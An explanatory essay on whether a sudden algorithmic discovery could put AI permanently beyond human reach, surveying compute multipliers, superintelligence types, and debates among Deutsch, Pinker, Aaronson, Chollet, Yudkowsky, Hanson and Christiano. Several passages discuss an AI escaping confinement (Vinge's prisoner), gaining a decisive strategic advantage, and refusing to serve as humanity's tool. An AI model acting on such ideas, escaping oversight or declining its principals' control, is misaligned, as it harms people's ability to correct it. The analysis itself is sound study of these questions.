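# Whether a newly discovered algorithm for general intelligence would suddenly put AI beyond human reach

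## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that could learn and reason across the whole range of tasks that people manage. Researchers have argued about how such a system would arrive since at least 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote about the coming of superhuman machines. Some expect somebody to discover a better algorithm for general intelligence, meaning a step-by-step method for learning and reasoning. AI would then soon go from unimpressive to far beyond any human, and people would have no way to catch up. Others think this is unlikely, because most technologies improve in many modest steps and worse versions usually appear before good ones. Still others doubt that anyone can say much about a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

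Much of this disagreement arises because the claim is several claims about different matters. Someone can accept one and reject another, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to another.

### Algorithms, compute and data

An AI system's ability depends on its data, training compute and algorithms. For example, a translation program may learn French from pairs of sentences, one in each language. Its engineers can give it more data by collecting more pairs. They can also buy more chips and train a bigger program for longer. This increases training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Or they can improve the algorithm without adding data or chips, for example by letting the program compare every word in a sentence with every other word instead of reading from left to right and keeping a running memory.

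The standard measure of such an improvement is its compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example that uses dollars to stand for compute. If a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%, an idea with a multiplier of 2 gets the same results for $5 million and $50 million. Amodei says the leading companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10.

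A new algorithm might make training compute 10 times as effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a laboratory without the algorithm would reach the leader's present level in roughly twenty months just by buying chips. The leader will have advanced by then, but an ordinary multiplier still gives it only a head start, which is much weaker than a gap nobody can close.

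The multiplier need not be a single number, though. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a function of compute, *f*(*C*): the new method, using compute *C*/*f*(*C*), matches the old method using *C*. Suppose that each method's error, above some floor that neither can get below, falls as a power of compute, as *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *bC*^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

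*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × *C*^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents α and β are equal, *C* cancels and the multiplier is constant. If β is larger, the multiplier grows with the budget, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

Gundlach and colleagues found a scale-dependent improvement when they compared two designs for language models. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The newer one, the transformer, compares words with each other directly and underlies today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. These were tiny models, with fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. But the pattern matters here because a scale-dependent improvement can look small in an experiment with little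 compute and become much larger with more.

Credit for past progress is also hard to divide between algorithms and scale, because when a method helps only at scale, some of the gain comes from both. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) attributed 60–95% of the recent performance gains in language models to greater scale and only 5–40% to algorithms.

In the extreme case, no finite compute multiplier exists, because the old method levels off below what the new one achieves, however much compute it gets. The claim that people could never catch up requires something like this case, with the human brain in place of the old method. A compute multiplier can't show whether that is possible, because it only compares one machine method with another.

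### Speed, numbers and quality

Most writers who compare machines with people borrow their terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. To meet Bostrom's threshold, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to *Collective superintelligence*, an entry by Leo and Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo write in *Quality superintelligence*.

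The first two forms differ on tasks that are hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. Quality is harder to define. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the difference between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. The guide notes that there is no obvious way to multiply qualitative intelligence by a factor. This makes it hard to forecast.

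A speed advantage means doing what a human mind does, only faster. A qualitative advantage means thinking in ways that a human mind could not match with any practical amount of extra time. The definition says "practical" because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience could in principle carry out every step of any computer program by hand, though the job might take billions of years. The border between faster thinking and different thinking is therefore blurry, although Vinge thought that a dog's mind would not arrive at human insights however fast it ran.

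With more chips, the same program can run faster or in more copies. An algorithmic improvement that only saves compute has the same effect. To put AI suddenly beyond human reach, a new algorithm would have to do something other than save compute, or save so much that the difference no longer matters.

Bostrom adds that each form could eventually produce the others. A fast enough mind, for example, could do the research that leads to a deeper one. In his terms, the forms differ in direct reach but share the same indirect reach. This argument also works in humanity's favour, though people usually take it as a reason to worry about speed alone. If a large, well-organised group of ordinary minds can eventually build whatever a deeper mind could build, then people might also overcome a qualitative advantage, given enough time.

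### The claim in five steps

The full claim, that a newly discovered algorithm would suddenly put AI beyond human reach for good, needs all of the following.

1. A much better general method exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.
2. Researchers would find it in one step or a few, without nearly-as-good precursors along the way.
3. Its first versions would soon land far above human level.
4. The advantage would be one that more time, more people or better tools cannot make up.
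5. People could not recover by copying the system, using it or restraining it.

People who accept step 1 usually believe in a simple core, a short set of principles that yields general intelligence once somebody finds it. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, raises a possibility that is awkward for this view. The simple core may already be in use in the form of deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on which nearly all current AI rests. The major discovery would then already have been made, and what remains would be mostly hardware and adjustment.

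Step 2 depends on whether the new system has precursors, which are earlier, slightly worse systems that already do part of what it does. AI Impacts gives the example of an excellent new audio player, which can spread to millions of computers overnight and change very little because those computers already had a player almost as good. Without precursors, the arrival of the new system would be a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate.

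Step 3 is a separate claim because an invention can be sudden and still start at a low level. The first aeroplane did something new, but it did not go very far, fast or high. AI Impacts also argues that human beings are examples of limited general intelligence. General intelligence can evidently exist at a modest level, so there is no obvious reason why a machine version would have to skip that level. Defenders of step 3 reply that a machine could pass through the human range quickly even if it started at the bottom. The passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it is called takeoff. Many writers expect recursive self-improvement to drive it, with AI systems improving AI systems so that each gain helps to produce the next.

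Step 4 is the demanding one. It compares the new method with humanity's research institutions, given years and every tool they have, including the AI systems that existed before the discovery. A method that beats every individual expert could still fail to meet this standard.

Step 5 also denies that people could be in a tolerable position if the gap in ability were permanent. Rivals can steal an algorithm, since it is information, or rediscover it once they know it exists. People also benefit from plenty of things they cannot match. And a system that needs chips and electricity depends, at least at first, on whoever controls them. Step 5 holds only if all of these remedies fail. In its strongest version, it involves a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all opposition. The holder might be the AI system, or the company or government that runs it.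 In the second case, some people would have lost to other people, which is a different disaster from losing to an AI.

The claim needs all five steps to be true, so moderate doubts about each can make the whole unlikely. For illustration, if each step had an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the whole claim would have a chance of about 33%; at 50% each, it would be about 3%. The probabilities have to be conditional because the steps are related. A very simple core would make a sudden discovery more likely, and perhaps also a high starting point, so multiplying the five probabilities as if the steps were independent would give too low an estimate.

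The failure of one step would also be no reason for calm. If step 2 failed and AI improved without a jump, progress could still feed on itself and speed up until people lost track of it. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but the two could look much alike from the outside.

### What "uncatchable" can mean

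Writers who say that people could not keep up with an AI system mean at least three different things: that people could not match its performance, understand its work, or respond to it in time.

In November 2026 a reporter gave South Korea's university entrance exam to Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) reports that the model answered all 74 reading and mathematics questions correctly, in less than five minutes by the model's own estimate. The test was informal, but no student works at that pace, so in this narrow sense people cannot match the performance, though they can still understand it. A teacher can check every answer against the official key and explain why it is right, and taking a week to do so would cause no harm.

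A neural network that reads handwritten postcodes is almost the reverse. Most adults read postcodes about as well as it does, and a human clerk has ample time to correct its mistakes. But nobody can look at its thousands of internal numbers and follow, step by step, why it mistook a smudge for a 7. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, illustrates the third meaning. It may be short enough for a competent programmer to read in an afternoon, and it may do only what a patient intruder could do by hand, but it can spread around the world before the programmer starts reading it.

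The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A speed advantage alone is enough to make a timely response impossible, and the obvious remedy is to slow the system down or make it wait for permission. That helps much less if people could not follow the system's work at any speed. Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone may be able to check a mathematical proof line by line even though they could never have found it, and software can sometimes confirm a proof that no person has followed. Much of step 5 depends on where people's understanding would fall between "we could have done this ourselves" and "we have no idea what this is". Performance is separate from both speed and understanding, since people have long lived with machines that outdo them at particular jobs. Step 4 is mainly about performance, so evidence that AI is opaque or fast does not establish it.

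In late November 2026 AI was ahead of people on some kinds of work and clearly behind on others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that leading models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models were weaker at judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also had more trouble with everyday research than the working-week figure suggests. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had a success rate of 46% in October on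 internal tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

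## Can a better method do what more speed cannot?

Step 4 of the claim requires an advantage that people could not make up with more time, more people or better tools. Speed alone does not provide one. The machine would need to have a better method of thinking, and people would need to be unable to get the benefit of that method for themselves.

### Fast minds and different minds

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished faster minds from better ones in an argument about safety. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In reply, Vinge imagined a person locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity".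 "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He admitted that it was hard to say what it would be like, but illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

The example is convincing about dogs, but step 4 also requires that some machine could surpass people as people surpass dogs, and the example gives no evidence for that. Perhaps the difference between dogs and people is a threshold that a species crosses only once.

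Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, asked a mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would be a superintelligence if it were sped up enough. His answer uses the universal Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by simple rules and can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person of normal intelligence can do the same, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. Bostrom assumed that whatever a superintelligence does is also computation, so a sped-up person who followed the right program could be a superintelligence. He guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise.

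He then extended the argument to twenty poodles. A trainer teaches them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine. Somebody copies their brains into an enormous computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a tape, following its instructions. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the majority answer counts, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. If the tape holds a program for general intelligence, the dogs can together perform feats of genius.

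The poodles only carry out the steps, and all the intelligence is in the program. This fits Vinge's view that speed alone would not make a dog any smarter. It also exposes a weakness in the comforting half of Bostrom's argument, because no poodle understands anything the kennel computes. A person running the program on scrap paper would be in much the same position. At one step a second, they would also need about 32 years to reproduce what a machine taking a billion steps a second does in one second.

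### Can people explain anything a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks there is a threshold and that people have already passed it. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. An artificial general intelligence would be another universal explainer. It could be faster than people or have more memory, but it could not understand anything that people cannot.

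In *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch for the argument, and Deutsch divided it into hardware and software. The hardware half rests on the universality of computation. Deutsch explains in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012) that a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate anything physical objects do, as finely as one likes, given enough time and memory. Brains are general-purpose computers in this sense. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

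The software half concerns explanations. Deutsch shares the philosopher Karl Popper's view that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. On this view, any thinking being, biological or artificial, must fundamentally work this way, so a machine has no deeper method to discover. Deutsch told Patel that if a machine had a special component for insights that people lack, that component would itself be a computer. Engineers could then build a device that sent the same signals and attach it to a human brain.

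One objection is that nobody has unlimited memory. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor points out that a truly universal machine needs an infinite tape, and that a limit on how much a mind can remember is also a limit on which theories it can hold. Writing things down does not fully solve the problem. A person can store a million lines of argument in a filing cabinet, but to see how two of them relate, they have to think about both at once. If an idea makes sense only when somebody holds a thousand parts of it in mind together, written notes may be of little use.

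Another contributor argues that computing a result is different from understanding it. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its values are soon too large to write down, but they still couldn't explain the answer to themselves. A third contributor accepts that a slowly augmented brain might come to understand anything. But that future self could not necessarily explain it to the present one, just as an adult cannot explain to a kindergartner what group theory, a branch of abstract algebra, implies for semiconductor physics.

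This last reply supports most of Deutsch's position in the very long run, but that position depends heavily on technology. He assumes that the hardware that speeds up machines will also speed up human thought. Patel disputed this, and he seems right, since an engineer can add memory to a computer in minutes, while nobody knows how to add working memory to a brain. If the machine came first, people would be behind until somebody solved that problem. Deutsch's argument gives a reason to expect that the gap could eventually close, but not an estimate of when.

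Differences among people raise a further difficulty. Patel cited a survey that put 21–24% of Americans in its lowest class of literacy, which includes people who cannot add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch argued that there were too many of them for defective brains to be the cause of their low literacy. He said that they could in principle have created the theory of quantum computing, but that they would have to acquire different ideas, a different culture and a reason to want them. So beings with the same universal range can differ enormously in what they achieve. In a 2012 essay, Deutsch wrote that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people.

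Deutsch himself attributes those differences mostly to software, so better software might put a machine far ahead of every person without taking it outside the human range. Universality determines which explanations a mind could eventually reach, but Step 4 also depends on how long it takes to reach them.

### What a better method can gain

Deutsch (2019) describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas far too large for anyone to exhaust. He notes that chess programs have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 by confining their search ever more narrowly to promising moves. He argues that this would not work for general intelligence, because it must be free to consider any idea. Still, if thinking is a search, one mind can be better than another at choosing where to look, and this advantage can be much larger than any advantage from speed.

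In one puzzle, a hall has *n* lamps and *n* switches. Each switch reverses a particular set of lamps, turning lit ones off and dark ones on. Some combination of switches lights every lamp, and the task is to find it. Each switch can be pressed or left alone, so there are 2^*n* combinations. The crudest method, brute-force search, tries them one after another. At a billion checks a second, a machine makes 8.64 × 10^13 checks in a day, which is enough for about 46 switches, since 2^46 is about 7 × 10^13.

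A machine 1,000 times faster can handle about 56 switches. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, and 1,000 is roughly 2^10, so the faster machine gains about ten switches. In general, a machine *k* times faster gains log₂ *k* switches, so even the million-fold speed of Vinge's prisoner would add only about 20.

A much better method is to write an equation for each lamp, in which each switch is an unknown that equals 1 if pressed and 0 if left alone. The unknowns are then eliminated one at a time, as pupils do at school with two equations. This takes about *n*³ steps. If a step takes as long as a check did, the slow machine can handle about 44,000 switches in a day. Brute force would require trying a number of combinations with more than 13,000 digits, and no increase in speed would make that possible.

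This is an extreme case of a scale-dependent improvement. With ten switches, the old method needs 1,024 checks and the new one needs about 1,000 steps. With 46 switches, the old method needs 70 trillion checks and the new one needs about 97,000 steps.

Many problems have no such shortcut, however. Suppose instead that each lamp lights when at least one of three given switches is in the right position. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case of this puzzle in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*, and most of them believe that none exists. A cleverer search that needed 2^(*n*/2) steps would let the slow machine handle about 92 switches instead of 46, still far short of 44,000. A combination lock that gives no sign until every digit is right is harder still, because the only way to open it is to try the combinations.

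People also think with shortcuts rather than brute force. A scientist ignores almost all possible theories and considers a few that look promising, so a machine's method would have to improve on shortcuts that already work rather well. The example proves that a gap in method can exceed any gap in speed. It cannot show how much better the best possible methods are than the best human ones, and nobody has measured that.

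A better method gives whoever finds it an advantage only until people can use it as a tool. An engineer who would never have thought of eliminating the unknowns can run the procedure on an ordinary computer and solve the same puzzles. The computer can then check the answer for every lamp with about two billion operations, which takes two seconds on the slow machine.

### Is superintelligence a real quantity?

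In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued about whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that people should expect "better and better gadgets" rather than a wonder algorithm. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, admitted that he had no principled definition, but he imagined an AI that said whatever Albert Einstein would have said and thought a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were thousands of copies, along with similar versions of other great scientists and artists, he thought ordinary people would have little intellectual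 work left except understanding and using the results.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not brilliant about everything, since he resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would be "a rounding error", and progress depends on searching the small region where the true theories are likely to be. Aaronson answered that his example already allowed for this, because the machine copies Einstein, including his talent for finding shortcuts, and then runs faster.

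Aaronson is right about the logic, but his answer makes the example depend on Einstein's method. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, commenting on the debate, replaced Einstein with a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. Sped up a thousandfold, this scientist would probably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis added that such a man might have scored as well as Einstein on an IQ test, and he doubted that anyone could tell how much more Einstein would have produced with extra time. If that is right, scientific genius depends partly on having a productive way of looking at particular problems, and that approach can stop yielding results.

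The second round was about IQ. Pinker accepts that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that a single statistical factor, *g*, summarises this. But he compares *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines tend to have better sound systems, but knowing this doesn't help an engineer build a "supervehicle". In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anybody could recognise but which are a list of things people have imagined, with no single mechanism behind them.

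Aaronson thought that this confused whether people could recognise a thing with whether it could exist. People could recognise a perpetual motion machine, for example, even though none can exist. As a standard for superintelligence, he suggested a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He saw no law of physics against such a mind, and he doubted that human brains were anywhere near the limit, since evolution had to fit them through the birth canal. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device that plays music, does sums, stores books and carries conversations across the world. The sceptic could fairly complain that these abilities have nothing in common, yet a computer has all of them.

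The computer is a good counterexample to the claim that one mechanism cannot do many unrelated things. It does not refute Pinker's narrower point that nobody should treat intelligence as a substance that a machine can simply have more of. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related case against the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings fall roughly on one scale. If the linear model is wrong, a brilliant result on one kind of task does not prove that a machine has broad ability, nor does a silly mistake prove that it lacks it. This weakens forecasts that extend a line from mouse to Einstein upwards. It weakens step 4 much less, because step 4 requires a machine to be out of reach only on the tasks that matter for people's ability to catch up, such as research and engineering. A machine with several separate advantages would meet that requirement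 even if no single number summed them up.

### Intelligence and its environment

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, took a similar position to Pinker's in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system of body, surroundings, other people and culture. Human and octopus minds are each suited to their own way of life, so a newborn human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days.

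Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can do better than chance across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, then after two heads the next flip is still as likely to be heads as tails. Every method of predicting it is therefore right half the time on average. Chollet inferred from the theorem that general intelligence does not exist.

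Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem treats every possible world alike, including a huge majority in which nothing has any pattern. The real world is full of patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. Yudkowsky compared several ways of predicting flips. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias and useless for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias instead. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

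(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

After four heads and no tails, for example, the learning rule gives tails a one-in-six chance. It soon does nearly as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also adapt to a 7% coin. But it uses only the totals, not the order of the flips. If the flips keep repeating HTT, it settles on a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person notices the pattern and predicts almost every flip.

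A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule. If the flips are pure noise, the more general methods lose very little. Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the theorem "trivial" in this context, because it means only that nothing beats brute force on random problems. Likewise, elimination works on the lamps because their wiring has structure it can use, while no method helps with the lock because it has none. The theorem therefore fails as an argument against better general methods.

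It is harder to show that there is much room above people. Yudkowsky puts one method higher on his scale, Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. No ordinary computer can run it, and he calls it "utterly intractable". So people are not at the top of the scale in principle, but the coin flips don't show whether anyone can build something well above them with a reasonable amount of computing, which is an engineering question.

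Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's octopus example that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, though no ancestor of either had been there. He also expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate study, regardless of their reflexes. This seems a fair answer, because Chollet's example is about the parts of the brain that control a body, while step 4 is about reasoning.

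Two of Chollet's other points hold up better. According to his summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the environment is now the bottleneck on human intelligence, and most of that intelligence is in civilisation, not in individual brains. Pinker and Deutsch disagree about whether AGI even makes sense, but they agree on the first point. On Walker's podcast, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker said that knowledge about the world comes in only as fast as people can run experiments such as clinical trials. Deutsch agreed that a machine would need experiments to improve its own hardware, however fast it thought. A machine would have to wait for a five-year drug trial just as people do. But a machine with a better method might learn more from each trial or need fewer trials, so the bottleneck slows it down without giving people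 a way to catch up.

Step 4 already accounts for the point about civilisation, since it compares the machine with humanity's research institutions rather than a single brain. But the machine can use their libraries too. Yudkowsky notes that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, started with a vast store of human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and surpassed people after three days of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly and drug research does not, so the example supports him much more in mathematics, say, than in medicine.

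Yudkowsky gives another example of how far ahead one mind can be. A person in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have predicted that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. The solution could look like magic to them. But a teacher could supply the missing knowledge, and the person could then follow the design. Step 4 requires the machine's solutions to depend on something no teacher could supply, and the air conditioner is no evidence for that.

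### When people can borrow the method

People routinely use methods they could never have invented and do not understand. An accountant who has forgotten long division can still use a spreadsheet. The most serious objection to step 4 is therefore that people could use the machine's method as a tool, at least for problems like the lamps, where the method is a short list of instructions and anyone can check the answer.

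A method for general intelligence might instead consist of billions of numbers inside a trained network, which people could run but not learn from. They would then depend on the machine for every new result. They might still check some of its answers, but an economic plan whose results take thirty years to appear would be much harder to check. What players have learned from superhuman game programs is some evidence of how much people can learn from such a system.

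A general intelligence might also refuse to be a tool. Vinge thought that a machine far beyond every human intellect would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Deutsch reached a similar view from the opposite premise, that such machines would be people. He told Pinker that a creative system cannot be obedient, because nobody can tell in advance which ideas or values it will need to solve a problem. Pinker disagreed, arguing that a system's goals are separate from its abilities, so a machine could consider any idea while working on a new melody or a cure and still have no desire to leave the laboratory. If Pinker is right, people can keep the benefit of a method they could never match unaided. If Deutsch is right, they would have to persuade the machine to share it, and his assurance that technology will let people keep up with machines would depend partly on whether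 it agreed.

Even a willing machine would change what the word "tool" means. Aaronson remarked that people can call aeroplanes and smartphones mere tools only because people can still do so many things that the devices cannot. An astronomer who uses a telescope still decides where to point it and what the picture means. If a machine did both better, the astronomer might own every discovery without contributing to any. Whether that counts as catching up depends on whether people need to do the thinking themselves or only need the results.

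## Does general intelligence have a simple core?

People who accept steps 1 and 2, and so expect someone to suddenly discover a much better method, usually believe that general intelligence has a simple core. The longest argument about this began in 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who thought intelligence was mostly an accumulation of small things.

### Insights or accumulated knowledge

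Hanson, of George Mason University, shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time. Their posts make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its engineers make better tools. UberTool sells almost nothing and keeps improving its tools until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

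Hanson thought that something close to this experiment had already happened. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" besides the few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

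Yudkowsky thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. The mouse that team invented saves a programmer a few seconds but leaves the programmer's mind unchanged.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. They disagreed about whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson (2011) wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the result meant little, because contrarians usually win such debates.

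Hanson thought everything depended on how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. Yudkowsky's outcome would require one team to find an insight into thinking in general that let its AI look for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams combined. The AI would rebuild itself around each discovery, and within weeks it would know more than the rest of the world. Hanson did not think the speed of silicon or the ease of editing software would put one team ahead, since every competing team would have those too.

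He gave five reasons to think that such insights are rare. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that innovations of wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so a single improvement to all of it would be very rare.

Hanson's second reason was historical. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but it made the population they could support grow faster. Farming and industry followed the same pattern, and he thought the key each time was a better way of spreading innovations. If so, these advances were unlike a discovery that one team keeps to itself.

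Third, older AI researchers commonly believed that new architectures were nearly always old ones rearranged. This is weaker evidence, because old parts in a new arrangement can do new things.

The fourth reason concerned Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb. It was the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from it that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn. He then built Cyc, a huge store of knowledge. Hanson admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast, perhaps because it had too little content or the wrong kind. This weakens Hanson's case, because Cyc's slow learning despite its size is also what one would expect if architecture mattered.

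Finally, Hanson argued that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. He gave new architecture little credit for recent successes such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, which combined many small contributions. But if a better algorithm's advantage depends on scale, a success can require both the algorithm and cheap hardware.

Hanson also listed Yudkowsky's six reasons for the opposite view, with his replies:

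| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others | Brain chemistry, or the way people choose partners, could cause this without any difference in design |
| People make many characteristic errors of reasoning | Any mind trades accuracy against speed and cost, and cheaper computing will buy accuracy without a new design |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees | Human culture passed a threshold beyond which knowledge accumulates |
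| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | Many people cannot either, and nobody has shown that their brains lack a special architecture |
| The invention of science brought progress in many fields | Science needed enough people and communication, and no change in brains |
| Researchers working on AGI concentrate on architecture | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

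Hanson's replies offer another explanation for each fact without ruling out Yudkowsky's. Facts that fit both accounts can't decide between them.

### Complex and still sudden

Yudkowsky (2002) had earlier argued against a simple core in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He wrote that intelligence expresses a complex set of principles, and he blamed AI's previous failures on the search for a single essence. He called this search "physics envy". Physicists win Nobel Prizes by finding simple laws underneath complicated events, and AI researchers kept hoping to do the same by declaring that the secret of the mind was, say, deduction or parallel processing. He remarked that a person can know a bicycle consists of atoms without knowing how to build one.

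He described the mind as a system of specialised parts that depend on each other, like the organs of a body, which fails without a heart. On this view, AI could leap in ability even if intelligence has no simple core, because a complicated machine may also do nothing until its last part is in place.

He uses a simplified eye to illustrate why such machines are hard to evolve. If five independent genes each produce one necessary part, and each occurs in 20% of the population, the chance that an animal has all five is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. Evolution therefore builds a complex organ only where each addition is useful when it appears. Human designers can plan several parts and install them at once, so they could build machines that evolution could not.

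Simplicity and suddenness therefore don't have to go together. A short recipe might work badly at first and improve for decades, while a long one might start working all at once. Step 2 requires partial versions to be of little use, whatever the recipe's length. But a long recipe makes it less likely that a small team surprises everybody, because a system with many parts usually needs many people and years of work, which gives others time to notice.

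### Worse versions first

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, made an argument for the other side that does not depend on a theory of intelligence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anybody builds the real one. His second premise is that the slightly worse system would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. Incredibly powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that very powerful AI had already changed.

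He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. If he is right, people would live through several years of growth far above today's rate before output doubled in a single year.

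If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world. Christiano applies the same reasoning to generality. If generality is extremely useful, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it, so it will appear early and in a weak form.

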